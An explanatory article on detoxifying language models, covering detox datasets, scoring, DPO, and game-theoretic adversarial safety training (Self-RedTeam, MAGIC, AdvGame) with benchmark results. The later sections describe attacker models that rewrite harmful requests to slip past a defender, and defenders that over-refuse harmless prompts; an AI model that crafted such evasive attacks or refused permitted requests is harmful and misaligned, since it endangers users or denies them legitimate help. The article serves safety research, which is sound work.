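# Detoxifying language models as a leader-follower game when preference data is scarce

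## Detoxification, the data it uses and preference-based fine-tuning

Detoxification is the removal of toxic language (insults, slurs, threats, profanity) from text written by people or by a language model. Researchers have set up both tasks as Stackelberg games, a type of game from economics in which a leader commits to a move and a follower observes it and responds. In one version, a developer commits to a model, and an adversarial user then looks for prompts that break it. In another, a model that rewrites sentences moves first, and a toxicity classifier passes or fails each rewrite. In this second version, a developer can train the rewriting model on texts labelled only as toxic or non-toxic, even when nobody has collected judgements about which of two texts is better. How much that saves depends on what the data cost and on what the usual training method needs from them.

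### Two tasks under one name

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic sentence to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. In the dataset from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), a crowd worker changed "so why would anyone believe this moron?" to "so why would anyone believe this person?", which removes the insult but keeps the disbelief. Researchers usually treat detoxification as a case of style transfer, the task of changing how a text is written without changing its content.

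Model detoxification means training a language model not to produce toxic or harmful text itself. For example, if a user types "My brother forgot my birthday again, so I", the model might continue with "told the idiot to get lost" before detoxification and "rang him to ask why" afterward. As Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) note in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, pretrained models can produce toxic continuations even from harmless prompts, and researchers measure this with collections such as RealToxicityPrompts, which has 100,000 English prompts.

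Rewriting toxic text and making a language model less toxic have different criteria for success. A rewriter has to preserve the content of the original sentence, so one that turns every insult into "Have a nice day" has failed. A chatbot that declines to continue an ugly conversation, however, may have done what its developer wanted. The two tasks do share data. In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024) point to several projects that used civil rewrites of toxic sentences to train models to be less toxic. But a good score on rewriting insults is not evidence that a model will avoid producing them.

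Some toxic sentences have no civil equivalent. Logacheva and colleagues give the example "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", where the insult is the content, so removing it changes the message. Dementieva and colleagues later limited their definition of toxicity to vulgar or profane wording, excluding deep insults and hatred of groups. Even so, only 1,103 of the 3,521 toxic German sentences they considered could be rewritten. Text detoxification therefore applies only to toxic language that is offensive mainly because of its wording.

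### What supervision costs

Developers can train a detoxifier on parallel data, preference pairs or non-parallel data. Parallel data are toxic sentences, each with a civil rewrite written by a person. A preference pair is two outputs for the same input, with a label marking the better one. Non-parallel (or unpaired) data are separate sentences, each labelled toxic or non-toxic, with no rewrites.

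Published annotation prices do not quite follow the amount of work involved, mostly because the texts differ so much in length. Writing a sentence takes more work than choosing between two, and choosing takes more work than ticking a box. Logacheva and colleagues paid about $0.07 for each short sentence that ended up with an acceptable rewrite. For a preference label, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67, based on 304 words of reading at $0.11 per 50 words. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports $720 for 2,000 comparisons with two annotators, or 36 cents per comparison, and *HRLAIF* (2024) reports ¥6.3 per pair with three annotators. At the per-word rate behind the $0.67 estimate, comparing two twelve-word sentences would cost about five cents, roughly the price of a rewrite, so preference pairs for short sentences are not obviously more expensive than parallel data.

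Labels alone are cheaper than either. The crowd workers on ParaDetox received one cent for a page of twelve toxicity checks, or two cents if their record was very good. With three to five workers checking each text, a final label cost less than a cent. Usually the developer doesn't have to pay for labels, because the labelled text already exists.

Language models have since made the other kinds of data less scarce. The 2023 estimate put a preference label from GPT-4 at $0.06, and *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* bought about 50,000 comparisons from ChatGPT for $100. Their quality was tolerable by human standards, since on summaries ChatGPT agreed with human annotators 63% of the time and the annotators agreed with one another only 69% of the time. For parallel data, *SynthDetoxM* (2025) used language models to write the civil versions. Dan and colleagues count about 16,000 pairs in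 German, French, Spanish and Russian. The argument from scarcity is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, although it still holds for languages and kinds of abuse that the available models handle badly.

### Jigsaw and ParaDetox

Two datasets recur throughout this literature. The first, named after Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, consists of comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters marked each comment as toxic or not, and also marked subtypes, which TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists as severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and identity attacks. Each record contains a comment and its binary labels, but no civil rewrite of the comment. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) had earlier developed a way to label personal attacks on Wikipedia at scale in *Ex Machina*. They collected crowd judgements on more than 100,000 comments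 and trained a classifier that matched the combined verdict of three crowd workers.

*Learning from Response not Preference* (Xie, Li and Zhu, October 2024), which models rewriting as a Stackelberg game, uses a part of the Jigsaw data that contains over 120,000 non-toxic sentences and 14,000 toxic ones. This imbalance matters when interpreting accuracy figures, because a classifier that labelled every sentence non-toxic would be right about nine times in ten.

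ParaDetox supplies the rewrites that Jigsaw lacks. Logacheva and colleagues took 7,000 toxic sentences from each of three sources: Jigsaw, Reddit and Twitter. A classifier had picked out likely toxic sentences, and the team kept those of 5 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that workers could read and rewrite them easily. The collection then ran as three small jobs on a crowdsourcing platform:

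1. Three workers each tried to rewrite the sentence so that it did not sound offensive and its meaning stayed the same. They could also answer that they could not rewrite it.
2. Other workers saw the original next to the rewrite and said whether the two meant the same.
3. Others again saw only the rewrite and said whether it contained offences or swear words.

The team paid for a rewrite only if it passed both checks, and for an answer of "I can't rewrite" only if at least one other worker agreed. For the checks, they combined the answers of three to five workers, giving more weight to workers who often agreed with the rest. They discarded any label with less than 90% confidence.

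Workers produced at least one acceptable rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences, and 20,437 rewrites in all, at a total cost of $811.55. Jigsaw comments were the hardest, with acceptable rewrites for 3,054 of the 7,000, compared with 4,947 from Reddit. This is because insults between Wikipedia editors, the source of the Jigsaw comments, seem to rely less on single swear words. Deleting or replacing a common swear word accounted for about 3% of all changes on Jigsaw, compared with 22% to 30% on Reddit and Twitter. Most rewrites are light, with an average of 1.36 changes per sentence, so a system trained on ParaDetox learns mainly to make small local edits.

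### Scoring a rewrite

A rewrite has to be civil, faithful and readable, and researchers score these separately. The definitions below come from ParaDetox, and Xie, Li and Zhu also use them.

- **STA**, style transfer accuracy, is 1 if a toxicity classifier judges the rewrite non-toxic and 0 otherwise. Over a test set it becomes the share of non-toxic outputs.
- **SIM** measures how much meaning the rewrite keeps. A trained encoder turns the original and the rewrite into vectors, and SIM is the cosine of the angle between them, so a word-for-word copy gets 1.
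- **FL**, fluency, is 1 if a classifier trained on judgements of grammatical acceptability accepts the rewrite and 0 otherwise.

The joint score J multiplies the three for each sentence and then averages over the $n$ sentences of the test set:

$$J=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{STA}(y_i)\cdot\mathrm{SIM}(x_i,y_i)\cdot\mathrm{FL}(y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the toxic original and $y_i$ the rewrite. J multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging over the test set, and this order matters. For example, suppose a test set has two sentences. One rewrite is civil but garbled, with STA, SIM and FL of 1, 0.8 and 0. The other is fluent but still toxic, with 0, 0.8 and 1. Neither rewrite is usable, and each has a product of 0, so J is 0. Averaging first would give scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, and their product would be 0.2, even though neither rewrite is both civil and fluent.

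Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020) showed in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* that averaging each metric before combining them can be misleading. They built a deliberately useless system for turning informal English into formal English, which either copied its input or returned a random formal sentence. When they took the geometric mean of the averaged metrics, this system scored 58.9, slightly ahead of two published systems at 58.7 and 58.5. On the per-sentence J, it scored 7.3, while the published systems scored 20.0 and 18.6.

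Papers do not always say whether J is the product of the average scores or the average of each sentence's product. Xie, Li and Zhu write J only as STA × SIM × FL. Logacheva and colleagues also describe it as a product of the three metrics, but their results table includes an older system with averages of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.52 and a J of 0.25. Those averages multiply to 0.30, and the gap is too large to come from rounding, so they probably calculated J for each sentence and then averaged the results.

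Even when averaged correctly, J is a rough measure. Logacheva and colleagues had six researchers judge 200 test sentences by hand and found that the automatic J hardly correlated with the manual one. A baseline that just deletes swear words got 0.46 from the automatic score and 0.21 from the human judges. Partly for this reason, the components of J have since changed. Dementieva and colleagues replaced the fluency classifier with a measure of character overlap with a human rewrite. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) compared that combination with two newer ones and found that it had the lowest correlation with human judgement in all nine languages tested. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes the version used in the 2025 shared task, where SIM gives 40% of its weight to the toxic input and 60% to a human rewrite, and STA includes a comparison with the toxicity of human rewrites.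 Work from 2026, such as *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) and *AMEND* (2026), still averages per-sentence products, but *AMEND* multiplies a swear-word check, word overlap with a human rewrite and a rule-based fluency score. J scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

### Fine-tuning on preferences

Developers with parallel data can train a rewriter as they would a translation system, by having it imitate the human-written version. Preference-based fine-tuning needs only comparisons between outputs, and developers have commonly used it to teach language models to be helpful and polite.

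It starts from a model of how people choose. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each output $y$ for an input $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If one rewrite has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, people should prefer the first about 73% of the time. If the rewards are equal, people should prefer each rewrite half the time.

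The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses this model in two stages. First the developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred output $y_w$ of each pair a higher score than the dispreferred output $y_l$, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset. Then the developer trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to produce outputs with high reward, subject to a penalty:

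$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this training, and the KL term measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from those of the copy. The KL term is included as a penalty because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Without the penalty, the language model could produce strange outputs that happen to score well, or repeat one safe sentence. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

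This works, but it means training an extra network and generating fresh text throughout. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found a shortcut in *Direct Preference Optimization*, known as DPO. The penalised objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is, the best model takes the reference probabilities, raises those of high-reward outputs, lowers the rest, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that everything sums to one. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which makes it hopeless to compute. But one can turn the equation around and write the reward in terms of the model:

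$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input, and the awkward term is the same in both. It cancels. What remains is a loss that involves the language model and its frozen copy and nothing else:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

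Here $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ serves as the reward. The gradient shows what each training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the right-hand bracket raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the other. The $\sigma$ in front is a weight that is large when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order and small when it ranks them correctly. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weight. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO with the weight did as well as the two-stage recipe or better on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue.

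For example, suppose the input is "That's a stupid idea.", the preferred rewrite is "That's a bad idea." and the dispreferred rewrite is "That's an idiotic idea." The reference model gives the two rewrites probabilities of 0.10 and 0.20, and $\beta$ is 0.5. At the start, the trained model equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, both rewards are 0, the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69, and the weight is 0.5. After some training, the trained model's probabilities are 0.20 and 0.10. The ratios are now 2 and ½, the rewards are about 0.35 and −0.35, and their difference is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.41 and the weight to 0.33. If training had instead moved the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.40, the loss would have risen to 1.10 and the weight to 0.67, making the next correction stronger.

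If both probabilities in this example had fallen by half, the loss would have stayed at 0.69, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. DPO therefore does not by itself make the good rewrite likely. The value of $\beta$ determines how far the model must move to reach a given loss. To bring the loss down to 0.41, the odds of the good rewrite against the bad one must grow fourfold when $\beta$ is 0.5, but about a thousandfold when $\beta$ is 0.1.

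### When both rewrites are toxic

DPO needs a preferred and a rejected response to the same input. ParaDetox can supply such pairs, since a human rewrite is better than the toxic original. Jigsaw cannot supply them directly, because its toxic and non-toxic comments are not alternative responses to the same input.

The obvious remedy is to have the model generate the missing half of each preference pair. The model rewrites a toxic sentence, a classifier trained on Jigsaw data labels the rewrite, and a non-toxic rewrite is preferred to the original. But if the rewrite is still toxic, the labels can't be used to rank it against the original or against another failed rewrite of the same sentence. For example, "That's an idiotic idea" and "That's a moronic idea" are both toxic, so neither is preferred. Xie and colleagues call this incomplete preference.

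Training with DPO on a pair of toxic sentences, with each labelled as preferred once, does not teach the model that both are bad. At the start of training the two gradients cancel exactly, and later they pull the model back towards the reference model's relative odds for the two sentences. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts the loss to tied pairs, but if the data record only the tie, the loss treats two insults the same way as two polite sentences.

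Preferences are incomplete here because of how the sentences are labeled, since people can rank toxic comments by severity. Jigsaw later ran a contest on this task, with a January 2022 deadline, in which entrants scored about fourteen thousand comments and were judged against human rankings of pairs. San José State University's *Kaggle Competition Jigsaw Rate Severity of Toxic Comments* outlines the contest. But someone has to collect such rankings, so the data are no longer cheap.

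How much data is lost depends on how weak the rewriter is. If it fails on 80% of its attempts and a developer draws two independent rewrites for each sentence, both rewrites will be toxic in 64% of the pairs and both will be civil in 4%, leaving only 32% usable for DPO. Pairing successful rewrites with their originals still leaves out the failures, which are most of what the model produces at that stage. Xie, Li and Zhu proposed Stackelberg response optimization (SRO), which includes those failures in the training loss as well.

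## The developer as leader and the adversarial user as follower

Stackelberg response optimization is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm chooses its output first and a rival then reacts. The same structure fits model detoxification, where the developer releases a model and users then try to get harmful text from it. In most of the work below, "harmful" covers help with dangerous requests as well as insults and slurs, so the results are about safety more broadly, not only toxicity.

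### What committing first is worth

Let $x$ be the leader's action and $y$ the follower's. If $C(x,y)$ is the leader's cost and $U(x,y)$ is the follower's gain, the leader's problem is

$$\min_x\; C\big(x,y^*(x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^*(x)\in\arg\max_y U(x,y)$$

The action $y^*(x)$ is the follower's best response to $x$. This is a two-level optimisation because the leader has to solve the follower's problem to evaluate any $x$. The leader's best $x$ and the follower's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium.

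For example, suppose a developer can carefully screen a conversation, which stops any attack in it. The developer loses 1 by screening and 5 from an unscreened attack. A user gains 1 from an unscreened attack, loses 2 from a screened one (say, by losing the account) and gets 0 for not attacking.

| | User attacks | User does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer screens | developer pays 1, user loses 2 | developer pays 1, user gets 0 |
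| Developer does not screen | developer pays 5, user gains 1 | developer pays 0, user gets 0 |

If both choose at the same time, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A user who expects screening doesn't attack, so the developer has no reason to screen, but without screening the user gains by attacking. The only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone, is for both to randomise, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. If the developer screens with probability $p$, the user's expected payoff from an attack is $(1-p)-2p$, which is zero at $p=1/3$. If the user attacks with probability $q$, the developer's expected loss without screening is $5q$, which equals the loss of 1 from screening at $q=1/5$. The developer's expected loss in equilibrium is therefore 1.

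Now suppose the developer can publicly commit to a screening rate. At 34%, the user expects $0.66-0.68=-0.02$ from an attack and stays away, so the developer loses only the 0.34 spent on checks. A rate just over one third is enough to deter the user, so commitment cuts the developer's loss from 1 to about 1/3.

The commitment has to be binding. Once the user stays away, the developer would save money by quietly dropping the checks, and a user who suspected this would attack. A developer who doesn't know the user's payoffs exactly should also screen somewhat more than the formula gives. At a screening rate of 33%, an attack is worth 0.01 to the user, so the user attacks and the developer's cost jumps to 3.68. The same happens at 34% if the user loses 1.9 instead of 2 from a screened attack.

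Commitment gives the developer no advantage when the follower cannot adapt. Suppose the user attacks half the time whatever the developer does. The developer loses 1 by always screening and 2.50 by never screening, so it should always screen. If the user attacks a tenth of the time, the developer loses only 0.50 by never screening, so it should never screen. Announcing the choice makes no difference in either case, because an announcement helps only by changing what the user does. A fixed list of attack prompts cannot adapt, and neither can the frozen toxicity classifier that Xie, Li and Zhu treat as the follower. Training against either is ordinary optimisation, even if one describes it as a game.

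### Why papers disagree on who leads

Either the developer or the user can accurately be described as the leader, depending on what researchers are modelling. When they are modelling the release of a model, the developer is the leader because it fixes the weights before any user writes a prompt. The user is the leader in a conversation, since each prompt comes before the reply.

Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, make the defender the leader in each round of a conversation, since the attacker sees the reply before writing the next prompt. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Tiny Refinements Elicit Resilience*, instead call an attacking model the leader and a small "sentinel" model the follower. The sentinel adds fewer than 30 tokens to the attacker's prompt to steer a third model towards a harmless reply. They trained the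 attacker and sentinel together, using a toxicity classifier to score the replies. But they trained the attacker as though the sentinel were absent, so it never learned to anticipate the sentinel's response and is the leader only in the sense that it moves first.

The order of moves matters less than what the developer can observe. In the screening example, the developer had to act without knowing whether the user was attacking. If the developer could recognise attacks, moving second would be better than committing first. The developer would screen only attacks, the user would know this and not attack, and the developer would lose nothing. Attackers disguise their prompts so that the developer has to guess.

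In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, it can make no difference who moves first. If the developer can give the best possible reply to every prompt, it can fix all those replies in advance, and the attacker faces the same replies as if the developer had chosen them after seeing the prompt. This need not hold outside zero-sum games. A developer may benefit from committing to a response that would hurt its own interests if carried out, such as closing the account of every user who sends a suspicious prompt, because the threat changes what users send.

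### Zero-sum games and their safety guarantees

The simplest way to train such a defender is to have a model play against itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Self-RedTeam. As the attacker, the model receives a seed prompt, a plain request labelled harmful or benign. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a benign one for a program that reads public government files. The model rewrites the seed to make it harder to judge. Then, as the defender, it answers the rewritten prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A classifier labels whether the prompt and the reply are each harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.

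The core of the game is

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

where $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ the defender, $y_A$ the prompt and $y_D$ the reply. The reward $r$ is −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. The attacker also wins by getting the defender to refuse a benign request. Without benign seeds, a defender could win every round by refusing everything.

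Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this game, the defender's reply to any prompt is safe. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores at least 0. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt got an unsafe reply. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium value could be no higher than −1. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, and at equilibrium neither player can gain by switching strategies. They acknowledge that the proof does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here means only that the judge scores the reply as safe.

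The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but language models usually sample their replies. With sampling, the argument shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least 0. A prompt that gets an unsafe reply worth −1 one time in five, and otherwise a reply worth 1, still meets this condition with an average of 0.6. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, close this gap with a stricter condition called a subgame-perfect equilibrium. They put the attacker in the outer problem and require the defender to best-respond to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would never send. If every prompt has a safe fallback worth at least 0, a defender that sometimes gives an unsafe reply could do better by giving the fallback instead, so a best-responding defender never gives an unsafe reply. This conclusion is stronger, but it follows almost directly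 from assuming an optimal reply to every prompt, and finding a defender with that property is the hard part.

Wen and colleagues approximate it by alternating. They freeze the attacker while they train the defender for a number of steps, then freeze the defender and train the attacker. Unlike Self-RedTeam, MAGIC uses two separate models, because opposite goals can pull a single set of weights in conflicting directions. The core reward is still zero-sum. Both models learn through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several outputs for the same input. Each output's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage:

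$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. For example, if four replies to a prompt have rewards of 2, 2, 2 and −2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the three good replies each get an advantage of 0.58 and the bad one gets −1.73. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them.

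### Why AdvGame swaps rewards instead of negating them

In a zero-sum game, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker succeeds whenever the defender does badly for any reason. A prompt that makes the defender produce gibberish wins, because gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, but such a prompt is of no use to the developer. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that zero-sum rewards make the attacker's task too easy and leave the defender poorly trained. Their method, AdvGame, gives the two players goals that conflict but are not exact opposites.

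The defender should comply when the seed is benign and deflect when it is harmful. Deflecting means engaging with the user but offering safe, related information instead of what the user asked for. Paulus and colleagues reverse these goals for the attacker, which gains when the defender complies on a harmful seed or deflects on a benign one. The attacker therefore no longer gains from gibberish. It has to make the defender mistake a harmful request for a benign one or the reverse, which are the mistakes the developer wants to train away.

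AdvGame also uses two separate models. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model which can write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender, so sharing weights between the roles defeats the purpose. In their notation, the attacker $\rho$ turns a seed $s$ with label $c$ into a prompt $x$, and the defender $\pi$ answers $x$ with a reply $y$. The two models solve

$$\max_{\rho}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{att}}(c,s,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\mathrm{def}}(c,s,x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

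Each has its own frozen reference model, and the KL penalty keeps its output close to ordinary readable text, as in preference-based fine-tuning.

The rewards never appear as numbers in training. Instead, a language model acts as judge and picks the better of two candidates. One round runs as follows:

1. The attacker writes two prompts from the same seed.
2. The judge checks whether each prompt keeps the intent of the seed. If only one does, it beats the other automatically. If neither does, the round ends.
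3. The defender writes two replies to each faithful prompt.
4. For each prompt, the judge picks the reply that deflects better if the seed is harmful, or complies better if it is benign.
5. If both prompts are faithful, the judge compares them through their winning replies, using the swapped criterion, and picks the better attack.
6. Both models update on the pairs that the judge has ranked.

In step 5 the attacker plays against the better of the defender's two replies, so it trains against a slightly stronger defender than the current one. Paulus and colleagues found that this helped a little.

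### The losses and the equilibrium

Since every round produces winners and losers, both models can train with the DPO loss. The defender's loss is the one given earlier, with the attacker's prompt as input and $\hat r$ again standing for the reward implied by the change in the model's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{def}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

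The attacker's version ranks prompts instead of replies. Its implied reward for a prompt is $\hat q(x)=\beta\big(\log\rho_\phi(x\mid c,s)-\log\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c,s)\big)$, and its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat q(x_w)-\hat q(x_l)\big)\big]$$

Ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset of pairs. Here the models write new pairs throughout training, so each player's data change as the other improves. To keep training stable, Paulus and colleagues generate the text from a running average of each model's weights instead of its latest weights. They also tested a version that replaces the logarithm with a squared loss and doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption about how preferences arise. Its results were similar.

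Paulus and colleagues derive a Nash equilibrium for AdvGame, not a Stackelberg one. Neither model commits first in training, since both update in the same loop. The defender's objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and the best reply to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. The KL penalty gives each problem exactly one solution, $\pi^*$, which has the same form as in DPO. With $\pi^*$ fixed, the attacker's objective splits into a separate problem for each seed, each also with exactly one solution, $\rho^*$. The pair $(\rho^*,\pi^*)$ is therefore the only Nash equilibrium.

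In this argument the defender has the same best replies whatever the attacker does, so an attacker who committed first would still choose $\rho^*$. The Nash equilibrium is therefore also the Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker as leader, the order Wen and colleagues use.

However, $\pi^*$ depends on the seed and its label, while the trained defender sees only the prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues point out, has to infer the rest. Suppose that the same prompt can come from a harmful or a benign seed, that answering carries a penalty of 5 if the seed was harmful, and that refusing carries a penalty of 1 if it was benign. If a share $h$ of these prompts come from harmful seeds, refusing is better when $5h>1-h$, or when $h$ is above one sixth. The attacker influences $h$ by choosing how to rewrite each seed, so the defender's best reply depends on the attacker's strategy, as in the screening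 example, and the proof of a single equilibrium no longer applies. The proof also assumes that every probability can be adjusted freely, which is not true of a neural network. It therefore motivates the losses but doesn't guarantee where training will end.

### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and compared them with the original versions and with Self-RedTeam. The first four rows of the table show the attack success rate on HarmBench, WildJailbreak, DAN and WildGuardTest, which are public collections of adversarial prompts. This rate is the percentage of harmful prompts that get a harmful reply, so lower is better. Higher is better in all the other rows. Benign compliance is the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answers, and the last four rows measure general usefulness.

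| | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN attacks | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| Benign compliance, WildJailbreak | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 98.8 | 72.8 | 69.9 |
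| Benign compliance, XSTest | 82.4 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 75.6 | 88.0 |
| Knowledge, MMLU | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 | 69.3 | 64.8 | 69.1 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 29.4 | 25.9 | 30.7 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 26.4 |
| Open-ended answers, AlpacaEval 2 | 29.9 | 28.6 | 27.6 | 29.9 | 13.1 | 32.8 |
| Open-ended answers, ArenaHard | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 41.0 |

Attacks on Qwen succeed about 5% to 30% as often with AdvGame as with Self-RedTeam, and the model loses little usefulness. Results on Llama are more mixed. AdvGame does worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN, and the model refuses about three in ten of WildJailbreak's benign prompts.

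The comparison favours AdvGame in several ways. Liu and colleagues trained Self-RedTeam on four high-end graphics processors for roughly two to four hours, while Paulus and colleagues trained AdvGame on sixteen for up to 48 hours. Self-RedTeam used a 7-billion-parameter classifier as its judge, while AdvGame used general language models of 32 and 70 billion parameters. Paulus and colleagues also had to train the Llama version of Self-RedTeam themselves from the published code, and their copy seems weaker than the original. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% benign compliance on WildJailbreak for their own Llama, against 72.8% for the copy. They also report a drop of about 14% on AlpacaEval 2, while the copy's score fell by more than half. The Qwen results are more reliable because they use the released Self-RedTeam model.

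### How much the adapting attacker contributes

If the benefit comes from the game, it should shrink when the attacker stops adapting. Paulus and colleagues tested this on Qwen with an attacker that learned to write prompts in the right format but not to attack better. Attack success barely rose on HarmBench (from 4.7% to 5.1%) but rose more on WildJailbreak (8.5% to 16.6%) and DAN (10.3% to 15.0%). Other changes raised attack success more. It reached 14.1%, 30.8% and 20.7% on the same three benchmarks when the judge scored each reply on its own instead of comparing two, and 19.9%, 49.5% and 25.0% without the running average of the weights.

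Even with its attacker frozen, AdvGame did much better on Qwen than Self-RedTeam, whose attacker adapts throughout. Most of the gap seems to come from the judge and the training recipe. An adapting attacker still helps, especially on WildJailbreak, where it roughly halves the attack success rate.

Self-RedTeam's own tests also favour adaptation. On Qwen2.5-14B, Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender alone on a static set of prompts, adding ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers in both cases. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time against the self-play model and 50.5% against the static one. On HarmBench the rates were 6.4% and 8.4%, and on DAN the two models' rates were almost equal.

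MAGIC's results are strong overall, but its tests of the individual parts complicate the case for the game. On Qwen2.5-7B, Wen and colleagues cut attack success from 36.5% to 2.3% on WildGuardTest and from 70.1% to 19.8% on WildJailbreak. Self-RedTeam reached 25.5% and 44.2% on the same tests. The MAGIC-trained model still complied with 96.8% of benign prompts on WildJailbreak, down from 99.2%, and its general usefulness hardly changed. On Llama3.1-8B, attack success on WildGuardTest fell from 18.7% to 1.2%. The larger Qwen2.5-14B lost more usefulness, with its AlpacaEval 2 score falling from 38.1% to 31.0%.

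Wen and colleagues then removed parts of the game. Attack success on WildJailbreak was 19.8% with the full method, but 12.7% both with a frozen attacker and with no attacker, when the defender trained only on plain prompts. The model trained without an attacker answered only 49.6% of WildJailbreak's benign prompts. The model trained against a frozen attacker answered 91.6%, but it scored 23.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.2% for full MAGIC. The adapting attacker in MAGIC mainly made the defender refuse fewer harmless requests, but it also led to more successful attacks.

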